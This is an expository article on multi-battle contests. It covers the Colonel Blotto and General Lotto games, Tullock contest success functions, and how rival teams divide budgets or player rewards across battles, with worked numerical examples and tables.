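# How rival teams divide a budget across the battles of a contest, and when balanced battles receive more

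## Contests fought over several battles

In a multi-battle contest, two sides compete in several separate battles, and the combined results decide who wins or how much each side gains. The subject goes back to 1921, when the French mathematician Émile Borel described the problem later named Colonel Blotto. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, give the examples of presidential candidates competing for each state separately and firms racing for the set of patents behind a new product. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, add the defence of many websites against one attacker, and two firms advertising in the same regions. In all of these, each side has limited resources, and whatever it commits to one battle it cannot use in the others. It must divide them without knowing how its opponent has chosen to divide its own.

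A contest consists of several separate battles, each with exactly one winner. (Some authors call a battle a "battlefield" or "component contest".) Suppose team A and team B meet in three battles, and the team that wins two of them wins the contest. There can be no draw because the number of battles is odd. Team A has a budget of 100 and team B a budget of 80, so the budget ratio k, which is B's budget divided by A's, is 0.8.

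A budget is the fixed total that a side may spread over the battles. Most of the models also assume that unspent budget is worthless, a condition that Kovenock and Roberson call "use-it-or-lose-it". Campaign money comes close to meeting it, since it is worth little the day after the election. Under this condition a side has no reason to hold anything back, so it only has to decide how to divide the budget. The battles are still linked, because a side that spends a unit in battle 1 gives up whatever that unit would have achieved in battle 2 or battle 3. Kovenock and Roberson show that this link disappears if a side simply adds up the values of the battles it wins and pays for each battle separately, with no overall limit. It can then plan each battle on its own.

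### What a side divides

In the oldest models, each side divides a resource such as troops or advertising money among the battles. The amount x that it puts into a battle directly enters the contest success function, the rule that turns the two sides' inputs into chances of winning. Under the most extreme rule, the larger amount always wins. Under the milder lottery rule, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total put into that battle, so the smaller amount sometimes wins. Duffy and Matros (2017), in *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games*, give the example of Florida in the 2012 presidential election, which Barack Obama won although he and allied committees spent $69.3 million there, against $81.3 million on Mitt Romney's side.

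In other models, players have no fixed budget. A single player on each side fights in every battle, bears the cost of each unit of effort, and keeps whatever she does not spend, so she also decides how much to spend in total. *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources* (Snyder, 1989) analysed two parties competing for legislative seats, with costs in place of a Blotto player's budget. Suppose two equally able players compete for a prize worth 80, which goes to whoever wins at least two of three battles, and the lottery rule decides each battle. By the formula that Kovenock and Roberson give for this case, each player puts 10 into every battle. She spends 30 in total and wins the prize half the time, which is worth 40 to her on average, so she comes out 10 ahead on average.

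The budget a team divides can also consist of rewards promised to its players. *Dividing the Spoils* (Kuang, Lu and Zhu, 2026) models teams that field a different player in each battle and have a manager who does not fight. Before the contest, each manager announces how she will split the team's reward budget, promising an amount v to the player in each battle. The team pays these rewards only if it wins the contest, and the manager cannot keep any of the budget or use it for something else. The players see both teams' promises, then choose their own effort and bear its cost. Examples include a sports federation's championship bonus pool and the shares of work that a group of companies bidding jointly for a contract promises its members if the bid succeeds.

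A player's incentive to work is the difference between what she gets when her team wins and what she gets when it loses. A consolation payment shrinks that difference, so a manager who cares only about winning, and who is free to leave that money uncommitted, promises nothing for a defeat.

Troops sent to a hill affect the battle there directly, but a promise of 50 affects a battle only through the player's response to it. Her response depends on how costly effort is for her and on how likely her own battle is to affect the team's result. The manager also cannot fix a bad match-up by moving her best player, because the pairings are set before she divides the budget. *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests* (2026) also uses one player per battle and pairings that neither team chooses.

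### Winning many battles or winning most of them

A side may want to win as many battles as possible, or the most total value if some battles are worth more than others. It may instead want only a majority, regardless of the margin. Duffy and Matros illustrate the goal of maximizing total value with two firms that divide their advertising over several markets, since every market brings in sales whether or not the firm leads in most of them. Their example of the majority goal is the American Electoral College, the body of state electors that chooses the president, where a candidate needs more than half of the votes and gains nothing from a surplus.

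Even when all battles count the same, a team's best plan can depend on whether it wants to win as many battles as possible or needs to win a majority. Suppose team A could choose between a plan that gives it a 60% chance in each of three battles and a plan that gives it chances of 85%, 85% and 5%. The even plan wins more battles on average (1.8 compared with 1.75), but the lopsided plan is more likely to win at least two (74% compared with 65%).

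When battles differ in value, the best division of a budget can depend heavily on the players' goal. In an experiment designed by Duffy and Matros, two players with 120 tokens each competed under the lottery rule for four battles worth 35, 30, 25 and 10. Players who want as much value as possible should divide their tokens in proportion to the values, which gives 42, 36, 30 and 12. Players who want more than half of the total value should choose 40, 40, 40 and 0. Any two of the three large battles are worth at least 55 out of 100, while one large battle and the small one are worth at most 45. The battle worth 10 therefore never changes the winner, so players should spend nothing on it. The three large battles are interchangeable despite their different values, so each should receive the same number of tokens.

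The difference remains when budgets are unequal. *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games* (Duffy and Matros, 2015) covers three battles under the lottery rule when neither side's budget is more than three times the other's. Teams A and B, with budgets of 100 and 80, fall well within that range. If their battles were worth 45, 30 and 25 and they wanted to win as much total value as possible, A would put in 45, 30 and 25, and B would put in 36, 24 and 20. If they wanted a majority of the value, each would divide its budget equally among the three battles, because winning any two battles, but no single one, would again secure a majority.

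Sometimes the choice of goal makes no difference. Kovenock and Roberson describe such a case, which Borel and Jean Ville worked out in 1938. Two sides with equal budgets fight three battles of equal value, and the larger force wins each battle. If both sides spend the same total, neither can outspend the other in all three battles, so each wins one or two. Raising the average number of battles won is therefore the same as raising the chance of winning two. If one side has a larger budget, it could win all three, and this argument no longer holds. Snyder compared the two goals for political parties and concluded that they may lead to behaviour that differs in kind as well as in degree.

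### What counts as a solution

Each team's best division of its budget depends on how the other team divides its own. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each side, in which no side could do better by changing only its own plan. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses the example of two hunters who can bring down a stag only together. If both hunt the stag, neither gains by leaving to hunt a hare alone, so hunting the stag together is an equilibrium. Both hunting hares is another. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, built the theory for players who act independently and form no coalitions, so it suits rivals in a contest.

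A plan may be a pure strategy, which is one definite choice, such as putting 40, 40 and 20 into the three battles, or a mixed strategy, in which a side picks among several choices at random, such as tossing a coin to decide between (50, 50, 0) and (0, 50, 50). Some games have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds, because neither can then gain by changing strategy.

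Matching pennies is also a constant-sum game, one in which the players' payoffs add up to the same total however they play. Here the total is zero, since one player wins the penny that the other loses. Two teams that care only about winning the contest are also playing a constant-sum game, because their chances of victory always add up to one. The effort model is not constant-sum. In the example with a prize of 80, the two players together use up 60 in effort, and if both halved their effort, they would win just as often and keep more.

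In a constant-sum game, a side that plays its equilibrium strategy secures at least its equilibrium payoff, whatever the opponent does. Paarporn and Marden compare this to a worst-case guarantee in engineering.

Whether a contest has an equilibrium in pure strategies depends heavily on how inputs decide battles. Suppose A and B send forces of 100 and 80 into three battles, and the larger force always wins. No matter how A divides its 100, its two weakest battles hold at most 67 in total, so B can outnumber it in both with 80. B's two weakest battles hold at most 54, so A can do the same. No pair of fixed divisions is therefore an equilibrium, because the losing side could have won by dividing its force differently, and each side has to make its division unpredictable.

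Under the lottery rule, with the same budgets as before and three equal battles, neither side needs to randomize its division, because the opponent could not profit from knowing it in advance. By Duffy and Matros's result for three battles, both sides divide their budgets evenly in equilibrium. A then wins each battle with probability 5/9 and the contest with probability of about 58%.

### Whether to give up a losing battle

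So far the teams have differed only in budget, but real teams also have strong and weak players. Kuang and colleagues open with a contest of three battles in which team A is slightly stronger in two and much weaker in the third. A's manager might naturally concentrate her rewards on the two battles her team can win. B's manager can treat the third battle as safe and try to win one of the other two, since she needs only one more victory. Both teams therefore seem bound to specialise and to spend little on the third battle.

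Some numbers show how strong the temptation is, and where it leads. Suppose that, if both managers divided their budgets evenly, A's players would win battles 1 and 2 with a chance of 60% each and battle 3 with a chance of 10%. Suppose also that the odds in a battle move in proportion to the ratio of the two rewards, as they do in a simple version of the model of Kuang and colleagues. A player with no promised reward makes no effort and loses to anyone who has one. The managers now take turns to improve their divisions:

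| Situation | A's rewards (total 100) | B's rewards (total 80) | A's chance of winning the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both divide evenly | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 26.7, 26.7, 26.7 | 41% |
| A gives up battle 3 | 50, 50, 0 | 26.7, 26.7, 26.7 | 48% |
| B leaves only a token in battle 3 | 50, 50, 0 | 39.5, 39.5, 1 | 36% |
| A returns to battle 3 | 45, 45, 10 | 39.5, 39.5, 1 | 56% |

Giving up battle 3 helps A as long as B doesn't change its own rewards. But once A has withdrawn, B can win that battle with a reward of 1 and move the rest of what it was offering there to battles 1 and 2. With these numbers, B does better by reinforcing both than by picking one. A is then worse off than at the start, because its chance in each of those two battles is back to about 60% and it must win both, having no chance in battle 3. Yet B's reward of 1 leaves battle 3 almost undefended, and a reward of 10 would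 give A's much weaker player a 47% chance of winning it.

Each move in the table improves the outcome for the manager who makes it, but gives the other manager a reason to change her division again. In the actual contest, the managers commit to their divisions at the same time, each trying to foresee what the other will do. The question is whether any pair of divisions leaves both of them content, and whether in such a pair A would favour the battles it can win while B favours others.

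## The Colonel Blotto game: the larger force always wins

The Colonel Blotto game, the oldest model of these contests, uses the most extreme rule, under which the player who allocates more to a battle always wins it. Two players simultaneously divide fixed use-it-or-lose-it budgets over n battles. Each battle has a value z, the same for both players, and the values add up to 1. The winner of a battle takes its whole value, a tie splits it equally, and each player tries to collect as much value as possible.

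Borel presented the game in 1921 as an example in a paper on randomised strategies. He considered versions with continuous amounts and with whole units, according to *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024). Paarporn and Marden credit the 1921 paper with solving the game for equal budgets and three equal battles, but Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, say it contains no solution and credit Borel and Ville's 1938 book instead.

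Gross and Wagner (1950) introduced Colonel Blotto in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a memorandum for the US Air Force. Blotto, with B units, and an enemy, with E units, simultaneously attack a set of hills of different values, each using all their units. For equal budgets, Gross and Wagner extended the solution from three equal battles to any number. For unequal budgets, they solved the case of two battles, where each player chooses only one number because the units not sent to the first battle go to the second. This remained the state of the art until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal budgets and three or more battles of equal value.

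### Why no fixed division is safe

In the earlier example with forces of 100 and 80, each side could beat any fixed division of the other. Even a side with twice its rival's budget can lose battles if its division is fixed. Suppose A has a budget of 1, B has a budget of 2, and they fight over three equal battles. If B sends two-thirds to each battle, A can win any one of them by sending its whole budget there. If B instead guards battle 1 with 1.01, it has only 0.99 left for the other two, and A can win both by sending nothing to battle 1. A does even worse with a fixed division, since B can send slightly more than A to every battle and win all three.

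The same reasoning works for any number of battles, n, if B's budget is larger than A's but less than n times as large. However B divides its budget, at least one battle gets less than A's whole budget, so A can win there if it knows the division. B can win every battle if it knows how A has divided its budget. Both therefore have to randomise. Once B has more than n times A's budget, it can send more than A's entire force to every battle and win them all, even if A knows the plan.

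When budgets are equal, neither side can win every battle, but a fixed division can still be beaten. As Jayanti (2021) argues in *Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces*, the opponent can leave one battle empty and use what it saves to send slightly more than the other side to each of the rest. With three equal battles, the opponent then wins two and loses one, but with only two it wins one and loses one, so it gains nothing.

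### A budget that holds only on average

Randomising is harder here than in matching pennies, because the random amounts must add up to the budget every time. The economist Roger Myerson considered this the hardest part of the problem and dropped the requirement in a 1993 study of elections. In his version, now known as the General Lotto game, a player's total has to stay within the budget only on average. In Jayanti's example, a player with a budget of 1 and two battles tosses a coin to decide whether to send 1 to each battle or nothing at all. Half the time she spends 2, which would break the budget in Blotto, but she spends 1 on average.

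Kovenock and Roberson point out that the game with a budget that holds only on average also describes a contest over a continuum of identical battles, where the budget limits the average amount per battle. A party that makes promises to millions of voters is in roughly that position. The looser budget also makes the game much easier to solve, since a player can plan the random amount for each battle separately and only has to check that the averages add up to no more than the budget.

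Let A be the weaker side, with budget X_A, and B the stronger side, with budget X_B. (In the earlier example with budgets of 100 and 80, A was the stronger side.) The equilibrium follows from the requirement that each side randomise so that the other gains nothing by moving budget between battles.

Start with B. Suppose that in a battle worth z it picks an amount between 0 and some maximum T, with every amount in that range equally likely. If A sends x, it outnumbers B with probability x/T and collects zx/T on average, which is z/T per unit sent. If one battle offered A more per unit than the others, A would move its budget there. B therefore has to set T in proportion to z. Its average amount in the battle is T/2, and these averages add up to X_B only if

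T = 2zX_B.

Each unit that A sends now earns 1/(2X_B), whichever battle it goes to. So A's whole budget earns X_A/(2X_B), however A divides it, as long as A never sends more than the maximum to any battle.

A has to make B just as indifferent, and it could do this by copying B's random draw in every battle. But that would cost X_B on average, and A has only X_A. So A copies the draw with probability X_A/X_B and otherwise sends nothing, which brings its average down to zX_A in a battle worth z and to X_A overall. If B sends x to such a battle, its chance of winning is

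(1 − X_A/X_B) + (X_A/X_B) × x/(2zX_B).

The first term is the chance that A sends nothing to the battle, and the second is the chance that A sends something but B sends more. Multiplying by z shows that each extra unit earns B the same amount, X_A/(2X_B²), in every battle. B cannot gain by moving budget either, so the two plans form an equilibrium. A wins X_A/(2X_B) of the total value and B wins the rest. Kovenock and Roberson prove that, when both sides agree on each battle's value, the random amounts in each battle follow these same distributions in every equilibrium.

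With budgets of 1 and 2 and four battles of different values, the plans look like this:

| Value of the battle | Range of B's amount | B's average | A's average | Chance that A sends nothing | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 to 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0 to 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% | 25% |

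A spends on a battle half the time. When it does, it draws its spending from the same range as B and wins half the time, so it wins a quarter of the value. With a budget of 2, it would win half.

### When the budget must hold every time

A could not follow this table in the Blotto game, because it would sometimes have to send as much as 1.6 to the first battle and it has only 1. To use the Lotto plan under a hard budget, A must have at least the largest amount in the plan, 2zX_B. For n equal battles, each worth 1/n, X_A/X_B must therefore be at least 2/n. Roberson's solution shows that this is also enough, since both games have the same payoffs from that ratio up to equal budgets. With budgets of 1 and 2, the payoffs are the same if there are four or more equal battles.

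Myerson avoided the difficulty of making the random amounts add up to the budget. Suppose both teams have a budget of 1 and there are three equal battles, so that the amount for each battle should be uniform between 0 and 2/3. Borel and Ville used an equilateral triangle of height 1. The distances from any point inside it to the three sides add up to 1, so each point represents a way to divide the budget. The player must then pick points at random so that each distance is uniform between 0 and 2/3. One way is to draw the circle that touches all three sides and imagine a ball with the same centre and radius. The player picks a random point on the ball's surface and moves it perpendicularly onto the plane of the triangle.

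For more battles, Gross and Wagner replaced the triangle with a regular polygon that has one side per battle. Weinstein's *Two notes on the blotto game* later gave a simpler solution for three battles, in which the possible divisions lie along lines instead of filling an area. All these methods give the same chances of winning because each battle receives the same range of amounts.

With three equal battles, budgets of 1 for A and 2 for B fall outside the range in which Roberson found that the Blotto and Lotto games give the same shares, and the hard budget hurts the weaker side. B can send 1 unit to a randomly chosen battle and split its other unit at random between the remaining two. If ties go to B, an amount x of up to 1 wins A a battle with probability 2x/3, so A wins at most two-thirds of a battle on average, however it divides its unit. A can secure that much by skipping one battle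 at random and splitting its unit at random between the other two. This gives A 22% of the value, compared with 25% in the Lotto game. A's share falls in steps as its budget shrinks further, and A wins nothing once B has more than three times its budget.

The gap closes as the number of battles grows. Paarporn and Marden consider the Lotto payoffs an accurate approximation when there are about ten or more battles.

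The hard-budget game is even harder to solve when battles differ in value. Kovenock and Roberson show that the Lotto solution still applies if there are at least 2X_B/X_A battles of each value, which means four of each for budgets of 1 and 2. They also show that the Lotto amounts cannot be an equilibrium if a single battle is worth more than X_A/(2X_B) of the total. With these budgets the limit is a quarter, and the battle worth 0.4 in the table exceeds it.

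When there are many battles, players can use an approximate solution. In *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism*, Vu and Loiseau (2021) let each side draw its amounts independently, as in the Lotto game, and then scale them all to fit the budget. A player could still gain a little by deviating, but the possible gain, as a fraction of the total value, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of battles.

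### What the weaker side gives up

In this equilibrium, the side with the smaller budget gives up battles at random. It leaves each battle empty with the same probability, 1 − X_A/X_B, whatever the battle is worth. With 80 units against 100, it leaves a fifth of the battles empty and wins 40% of the value, on average. With 20 against 100, it leaves four-fifths empty and wins 10%. If it always abandoned the same battles, the stronger side would stop defending them and send those forces elsewhere, much as B's manager did in the earlier example of rival rewards.

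On average, each side spends the fraction z of its budget on a battle worth z, so both sides divide their budgets in the same proportions, however unequal those budgets are. The inequality appears only in how their spending varies over time or across similar battles. The stronger side sends something almost everywhere, while the weaker side sometimes sends nothing and sometimes sends amounts as large as its rival's. The winner-take-all rule causes this pattern. Under the lottery rule, where a smaller force still has some chance, the weaker side would do best to contest every battle, and with budgets of 1 and 2 it would win a third of the value instead of a quarter.

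The match between spending and value depends on both sides agreeing about what the battles are worth. Kovenock and Roberson also solve the Lotto game for players who disagree, and that game can have several equilibria with very different results. In their example, which has five equilibria, both players have a budget of 1. One group of battles makes up 81% of the total value for A and 9% for B, a second makes up 9% for A and 81% for B, and a third makes up 10% for both.

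In the symmetric equilibrium, each player collects 82% of what the battles are worth to it. According to the formulas for this equilibrium, each spends half its budget on the third group, 45% on the battles it prizes and 5% on those its rival prizes. In the equilibrium that suits A best, A collects 93% and B 54%. A then spends about two-thirds of its budget on the battles that B prizes, although they are worth little to A. This leads B to spend 97% of its budget there, so A can hold its own favourite battles with 16% of its budget against almost no opposition. A mirror-image equilibrium favours B. The budgets and values don't determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

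### Battles that favour one side

So far neither side has had an advantage in any particular battle. Vu and Loiseau add two kinds. One side may already have forces in place before the contest begins, as a party does in a state where most voters support it. Or its forces may be more effective: in airport security, it may take several guards to stop one attacker. In their model, A wins a battle if

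x_A > q × x_B − p.

Here p is A's head start, which is negative if B has more forces in place, and q is how many of A's units one of B's units is worth. If p is so large that B could not overcome it even with its whole budget, both sides send nothing and A wins.

Both sides may also send nothing to a battle that the weaker side there has enough units to win. Suppose each side has 4 units to send, and two battles are worth 1 and two are worth 2. A already has 3 units in one of the small battles, B has 3 in the other, and the large battles are even. Vu and Loiseau's formulas imply that both sides send all their units to the large battles. A unit sent there earns half a unit of value on average. Overturning a head start of 3 would take more than 3 units for a prize of 1, which is less than a third per unit. With these numbers, neither side sends units to a small battle where the head start is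 2 or more.

Smaller advantages reduce spending without ending it. Vu and Loiseau use the same budgets and values in an example where each side has a head start of 1 unit in one small battle and one large battle. In a small battle, the favoured side sends nothing half the time and otherwise sends up to 1 unit. Its opponent also sends nothing half the time and otherwise sends between 1 and 2 units, since anything less could not overcome the head start. The favoured side wins 62.5% of the time. The two sides together spend an average of 1 unit on each small battle, compared with 1.33 without head starts. The difference goes to the large battles, which also have head starts, but where 1 unit matters less relative to the prize. Combined spending on each large battle rises from 2.67 to 3 units.

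More effective troops work differently, because they don't protect a side that sends nothing. Suppose two sides with 6 units each fight a Lotto game over three equal battles. The first is even, A's troops are ten times as effective in the second, and B's are ten times as effective in the third. The formulas imply that each side spends an average of 5 units on the even battle and half a unit on each of the others. In each of those, the favoured side wins 95% of the time. Its opponent sends nothing nine times out of ten, but it has to send troops occasionally, or the favoured side could win with almost nothing and move its forces elsewhere.

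A side may also choose where to place its head starts. In a numerical experiment, Vu and Loiseau gave two players 10 units each to divide among three battles worth 1 each and one worth 5. One player had to place part of her budget in advance, where her opponent could see it. The more she placed early, the less she won, because she revealed her plans and had less left to place later. If she had to place a lot early, she did better by putting it all on the large battle than by spreading it evenly. For the Lotto game, Paarporn and Marden find that it is best to place early forces in proportion to the battles' values, which here would put five-eighths of them on the large battle.

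### New solutions in 2025 and 2026

Most Blotto models have a single resource, such as money or troops. Paarporn, Aghajan and Marden (2025), in *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games*, solved the Lotto game for any number of resource types under two rules. Under the first, each type has a weight, and the side with the larger weighted total wins the battle. Under the second, the defender must send more of every type to win, while the attacker needs to lead in only one. The second rule may apply to defending a computer network if malware, floods of traffic and deception of staff each call for different protection.

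Under the second rule, the payoff has the same form as in the ordinary Lotto game, but the sum of the attacker-to-defender budget ratios for each resource type replaces the single budget ratio. If the two sides have equal budgets of two types, the sum is 2, so the defender wins a quarter of the value, as it would with one resource and half its opponent's budget. With equal budgets of three types, the defender wins a sixth. Paarporn and colleagues also calculate how much of each type the two sides should buy when resources cost money.

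In another recent model, two players fight the same opponent on separate sets of battles. The opponent first divides its budget between the two fronts, and a Lotto game follows on each. Paarporn and Marden describe results, published by Chandan and colleagues in 2026, showing that neither player ever gains by publicly throwing away part of its own budget beforehand. A player does sometimes gain by publicly handing the opponent part of the value at stake on its own front. The opponent then has less to win there and moves forces to the other front, and the benefit of facing a weaker force can exceed the value surrendered.

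The original game still has no complete solution. Paarporn and Marden list the hard-budget version with unequal budgets and arbitrary battle values as an open problem. For the version in which a player must win a majority of the battles, they report exact equilibrium strategies only for contests with three battles.

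## Discriminatory power and closeness: what an extra unit of budget buys in one battle

In the Colonel Blotto game, one more unit in a battle either turns a loss into a win or changes nothing. In election campaigns and research races, by contrast, a little more spending usually makes victory a little more likely. How much more likely depends on how sharply the battle responds to spending and how one-sided it already is. A side that knows both can compare how much its next unit would improve its chances in each battle, and in many contests it no longer has a reason to randomise.

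### Turning spending into a chance of winning

Let x and y be the inputs of teams A and B in a battle. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012) compare the contest success function to a production function, which economists use to relate inputs to output. In a contest, however, the output is A's probability of winning, p, which rises with x and falls with y. B's probability is 1 − p.

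The most common version bears the name of the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study the pursuit of favours from government:

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r is the battle's discriminatory power. When r = 1, the formula is the lottery rule used in the earlier examples. Friedman used that rule in 1958 to study advertising budgets, but according to Robson's *Multi-Item Contests* (2005), later researchers on Tullock's subject almost entirely overlooked Friedman's paper.

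The table gives the chance of winning for the side with the larger input:

| r | 10% more than the rival | Twice as much | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 99% |
| 10 | 72% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

As r approaches zero, the battle becomes a coin toss that spending cannot influence. As r grows without limit, the side with even the slightest advantage is certain to win, and the game becomes Colonel Blotto.

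We can understand r as a measure of how little luck matters. Jia and colleagues describe models in which each side's performance is its input multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. With a suitable distribution for that factor, the chances of winning follow the Tullock form exactly, and a higher r means less noise.

A result by Baye and Hoppe on research contests leads to the lottery rule without any assumption about r. Suppose firm A runs 20 independent experiments, firm B runs 10, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. Each of the 30 experiments is equally likely to produce the best idea, so A wins with probability 2/3.

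### Why this formula

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived the Tullock form from a short list of axioms, which Yu (2025) restates in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*. A contestant's chance of winning must rise with her own input. The relative chances of any two contestants must not depend on what a third one does. Two contestants who swap inputs must also swap chances. Multiplying everyone's input by the same number must leave all chances unchanged.

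The axioms about rising chances and third contestants imply that each contestant has a score that depends only on her own input, and that she wins with probability equal to her share of the total score. If multiplying all inputs by the same number leaves the chances unchanged, it must multiply all scores by some common factor. The only continuous, increasing scores with this property are powers of the input, x^r, times a constant. Since the contestants' identities don't matter, the constant is the same for everyone and cancels.

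This argument needs at least three contestants, because the axiom rules out a third contestant's influence. Yu points out that counterexamples exist for two contestants, and Kuang and colleagues give one. Under their rule, the odds respond to a small percentage change in the ratio of inputs as if r were 0.6 when the inputs are equal and close to 0.5 when they are very unequal. The Tullock form is therefore convenient for battles between two sides, but other forms are also reasonable. Much of what follows also holds for rules like theirs if the local strength of the response replaces the constant r.

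Under the axiom of homogeneity of degree zero, multiplying all inputs by the same positive number leaves the chances of winning unchanged, so only the ratio of the inputs matters. Inputs of 100 and 80 give the same chances as 10 and 8, and it makes no difference whether a campaign counts its spending in dollars or thousands of dollars. But the axiom also implies that a candidate who spends $2 against $1 has the same advantage as one who spends $2 million against $1 million, which is hard to believe.

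Other rules depend on the difference between the inputs. Under the logit form, adding the same amount to both inputs leaves the chances unchanged, so 2 against 1 gives the same chances as 102 against 101. Jia and colleagues note that economists use this form less than Tullock's because several standard models then have no equilibrium in pure strategies.

### Advantages that do not come from spending

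One side may have an advantage even when both spend the same. Robson represents this with a bias α, a positive number that multiplies A's score:

p = αx^r / (αx^r + y^r)

When the inputs are equal, α is A's odds of winning. If α is 4, A's odds are 4 to 1, so A wins 80% of the time. To make the battle even, B would have to put in four times as much as A if r is 1, and sixteen times as much if r is 0.5, because a disadvantage is harder to overcome with money when the battle is less responsive.

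A bias preserves homogeneity, since doubling both inputs leaves the chances of winning unchanged, but a head start does not. In an example by Yu, three contestants put in 2, 1 and 0 units. Each also gets one free unit and wins with probability proportional to her total. The contestant who put in 2 has 3 of the 6 units and wins half the time. If all three double their inputs, she has 5 of 9 and wins 56% of the time, because the free units are now a smaller share of the total.

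### The return on one more unit

How much does a little more input raise A's chance of winning? The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. With the Tullock form and a bias, A's odds are

p/(1 − p) = α(x/y)^r.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log[p/(1 − p)] = log α + r log x − r log y.

When A adds a small amount to x, the term r log x rises by r/x per unit added, and the terms for the bias and B's input stay the same.

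The log-odds must then be turned back into a probability. The slope of log[p/(1 − p)] with respect to p is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), which equals 1/[p(1 − p)]. A small rise in the log-odds therefore raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two steps gives the marginal return, the gain in A's chance per extra unit:

dp/dx = r × p(1 − p) / x.

If both sides have 10 units in an unbiased battle with r = 1, the formula gives 1 × 0.25/10, or 2.5 percentage points per unit. A full extra unit would raise A's chance from 50% to 11/21, or 52.4%. This gain is slightly less than 2.5 points because the return falls as x rises.

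The factor p(1 − p) is the battle's closeness. It is largest when the battle is balanced:

| A's chance of winning | Closeness p(1 − p) | Gain from 10% more input at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.4 percentage points |
| 60% | 0.24 | 2.3 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.8 percentage points |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.09 percentage points |

Closeness hardly changes as the favourite's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, so a battle need not be exactly even to respond well to spending. At 90%, closeness is almost two-thirds below its maximum, and at 99% it is about one twenty-fifth of that maximum. At 99%, the favourite has almost nothing left to gain. The underdog could gain a great deal in principle, but spending 10% more barely improves its odds of 1 to 99.

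Closeness is the same for both sides, but the marginal return differs because it also depends on how much each side has already put in. Suppose A has 99 units in an unbiased battle, B has 1, and r is 1. One more unit raises A's chance of winning only from 99% to 99.01%, but it raises B's from 1% to 1.98% because it doubles B's input.

If a battle is one-sided only because one team has neglected it, that team therefore needs little of its budget to contest it. This is why A gained so much, in the opening example of rival rewards, by returning to the battle that B had left almost undefended. A one-sided battle offers both teams a poor return only if it stays one-sided when neither team neglects it.

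### When sharper competition lowers the return

When a battle responds more sharply to spending, meaning r is higher, the marginal return can rise or fall. A higher r increases the return directly because r is a factor in it, but r also affects p. If one side has an advantage, a higher r can make the battle more one-sided, and the fall in closeness can outweigh the rise in r.

This matters for teams because players differ in ability. Suppose A's player can win a reward v_A and pays c_A per unit of effort. She works until one more unit of effort adds no more to her expected reward than it costs. By the formula for the marginal return, her effort is then proportional to v_A/c_A, and her opponent's is proportional to v_B/c_B. (Their efforts also depend on the chance that their battle decides the contest, but this is the same for both and cancels.) A's odds are therefore

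[(v_A/c_A) / (v_B/c_B)]^r.

A player whose effort costs half as much needs only half the reward to perform equally well. The formula is the same as before, except that rewards replace direct inputs and the advantage in ability is also raised to the power r.

Take an extreme case in which both managers promise the same reward, but A's player has a 100 to 1 advantage in cost:

| r | A's chance of winning | Closeness | r × closeness |
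|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 0.237 | 0.024 |
| 0.25 | 76% | 0.183 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 0.083 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.0098 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

At very low r, luck keeps the battle fairly even, but rewards have little influence on the outcome. The return on extra reward rises with r until r is about 0.34, then falls sharply. The same percentage increase in reward has more than four times as much effect at r = 0.25 as at r = 1.

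Raising r increases the return on an extra unit of budget until the favourite's chance of winning reaches about 82%, and lowers it after that, whatever the size of her advantage. With a 2 to 1 advantage, she reaches that chance only when r is about 2.2. If r is at most 1, as most of these models require, raising it can therefore lower the return only where the advantage is greater than about 4.7 to 1.

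Robson's bias α has a different effect because it is not raised to the power r. When both sides spend the same amount, A's chance is α/(α + 1) for any r, so closeness stays fixed and the return rises in proportion to r. Robson therefore finds that, with equal budgets, both sides always spend more on a battle when its r is higher. With α = 100, for example, r times closeness rises from 0.0025 at r = 0.25 to 0.0098 at r = 1. The effect of r therefore depends on why a battle is one-sided, because a judge's fixed preference for one side gives the same odds at every r, whereas an advantage in skill matters more as r rises and luck plays a smaller part.

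### Dividing a budget to win as much value as possible

Suppose first that a side knows how its opponent has divided its budget and wants to win as much total value as it can. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*, compare its best reply to pouring water into a vessel. The side starts with the battle where an extra unit of budget brings the highest return. That return falls as the side spends more, and once it equals the return in the next-best battle, the side spends on both and keeps their returns equal.

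For example, suppose two unbiased battles have the same value, r is 1, and the opponent puts 90 units in one and 10 in the other. A side's first small amount of spending raises its chance of winning nine times as much against the 10 units as against the 90. A side with a budget of 20 should put all of it into the weakly defended battle, because the return there doesn't fall to the level of the other battle until it has spent 20 units. It then wins 0.67 battles on average, compared with 0.6 if it puts 10 units in each. If r were below 1, it would spend at least a little in both, since the return on the first tiny amount would be unlimited.

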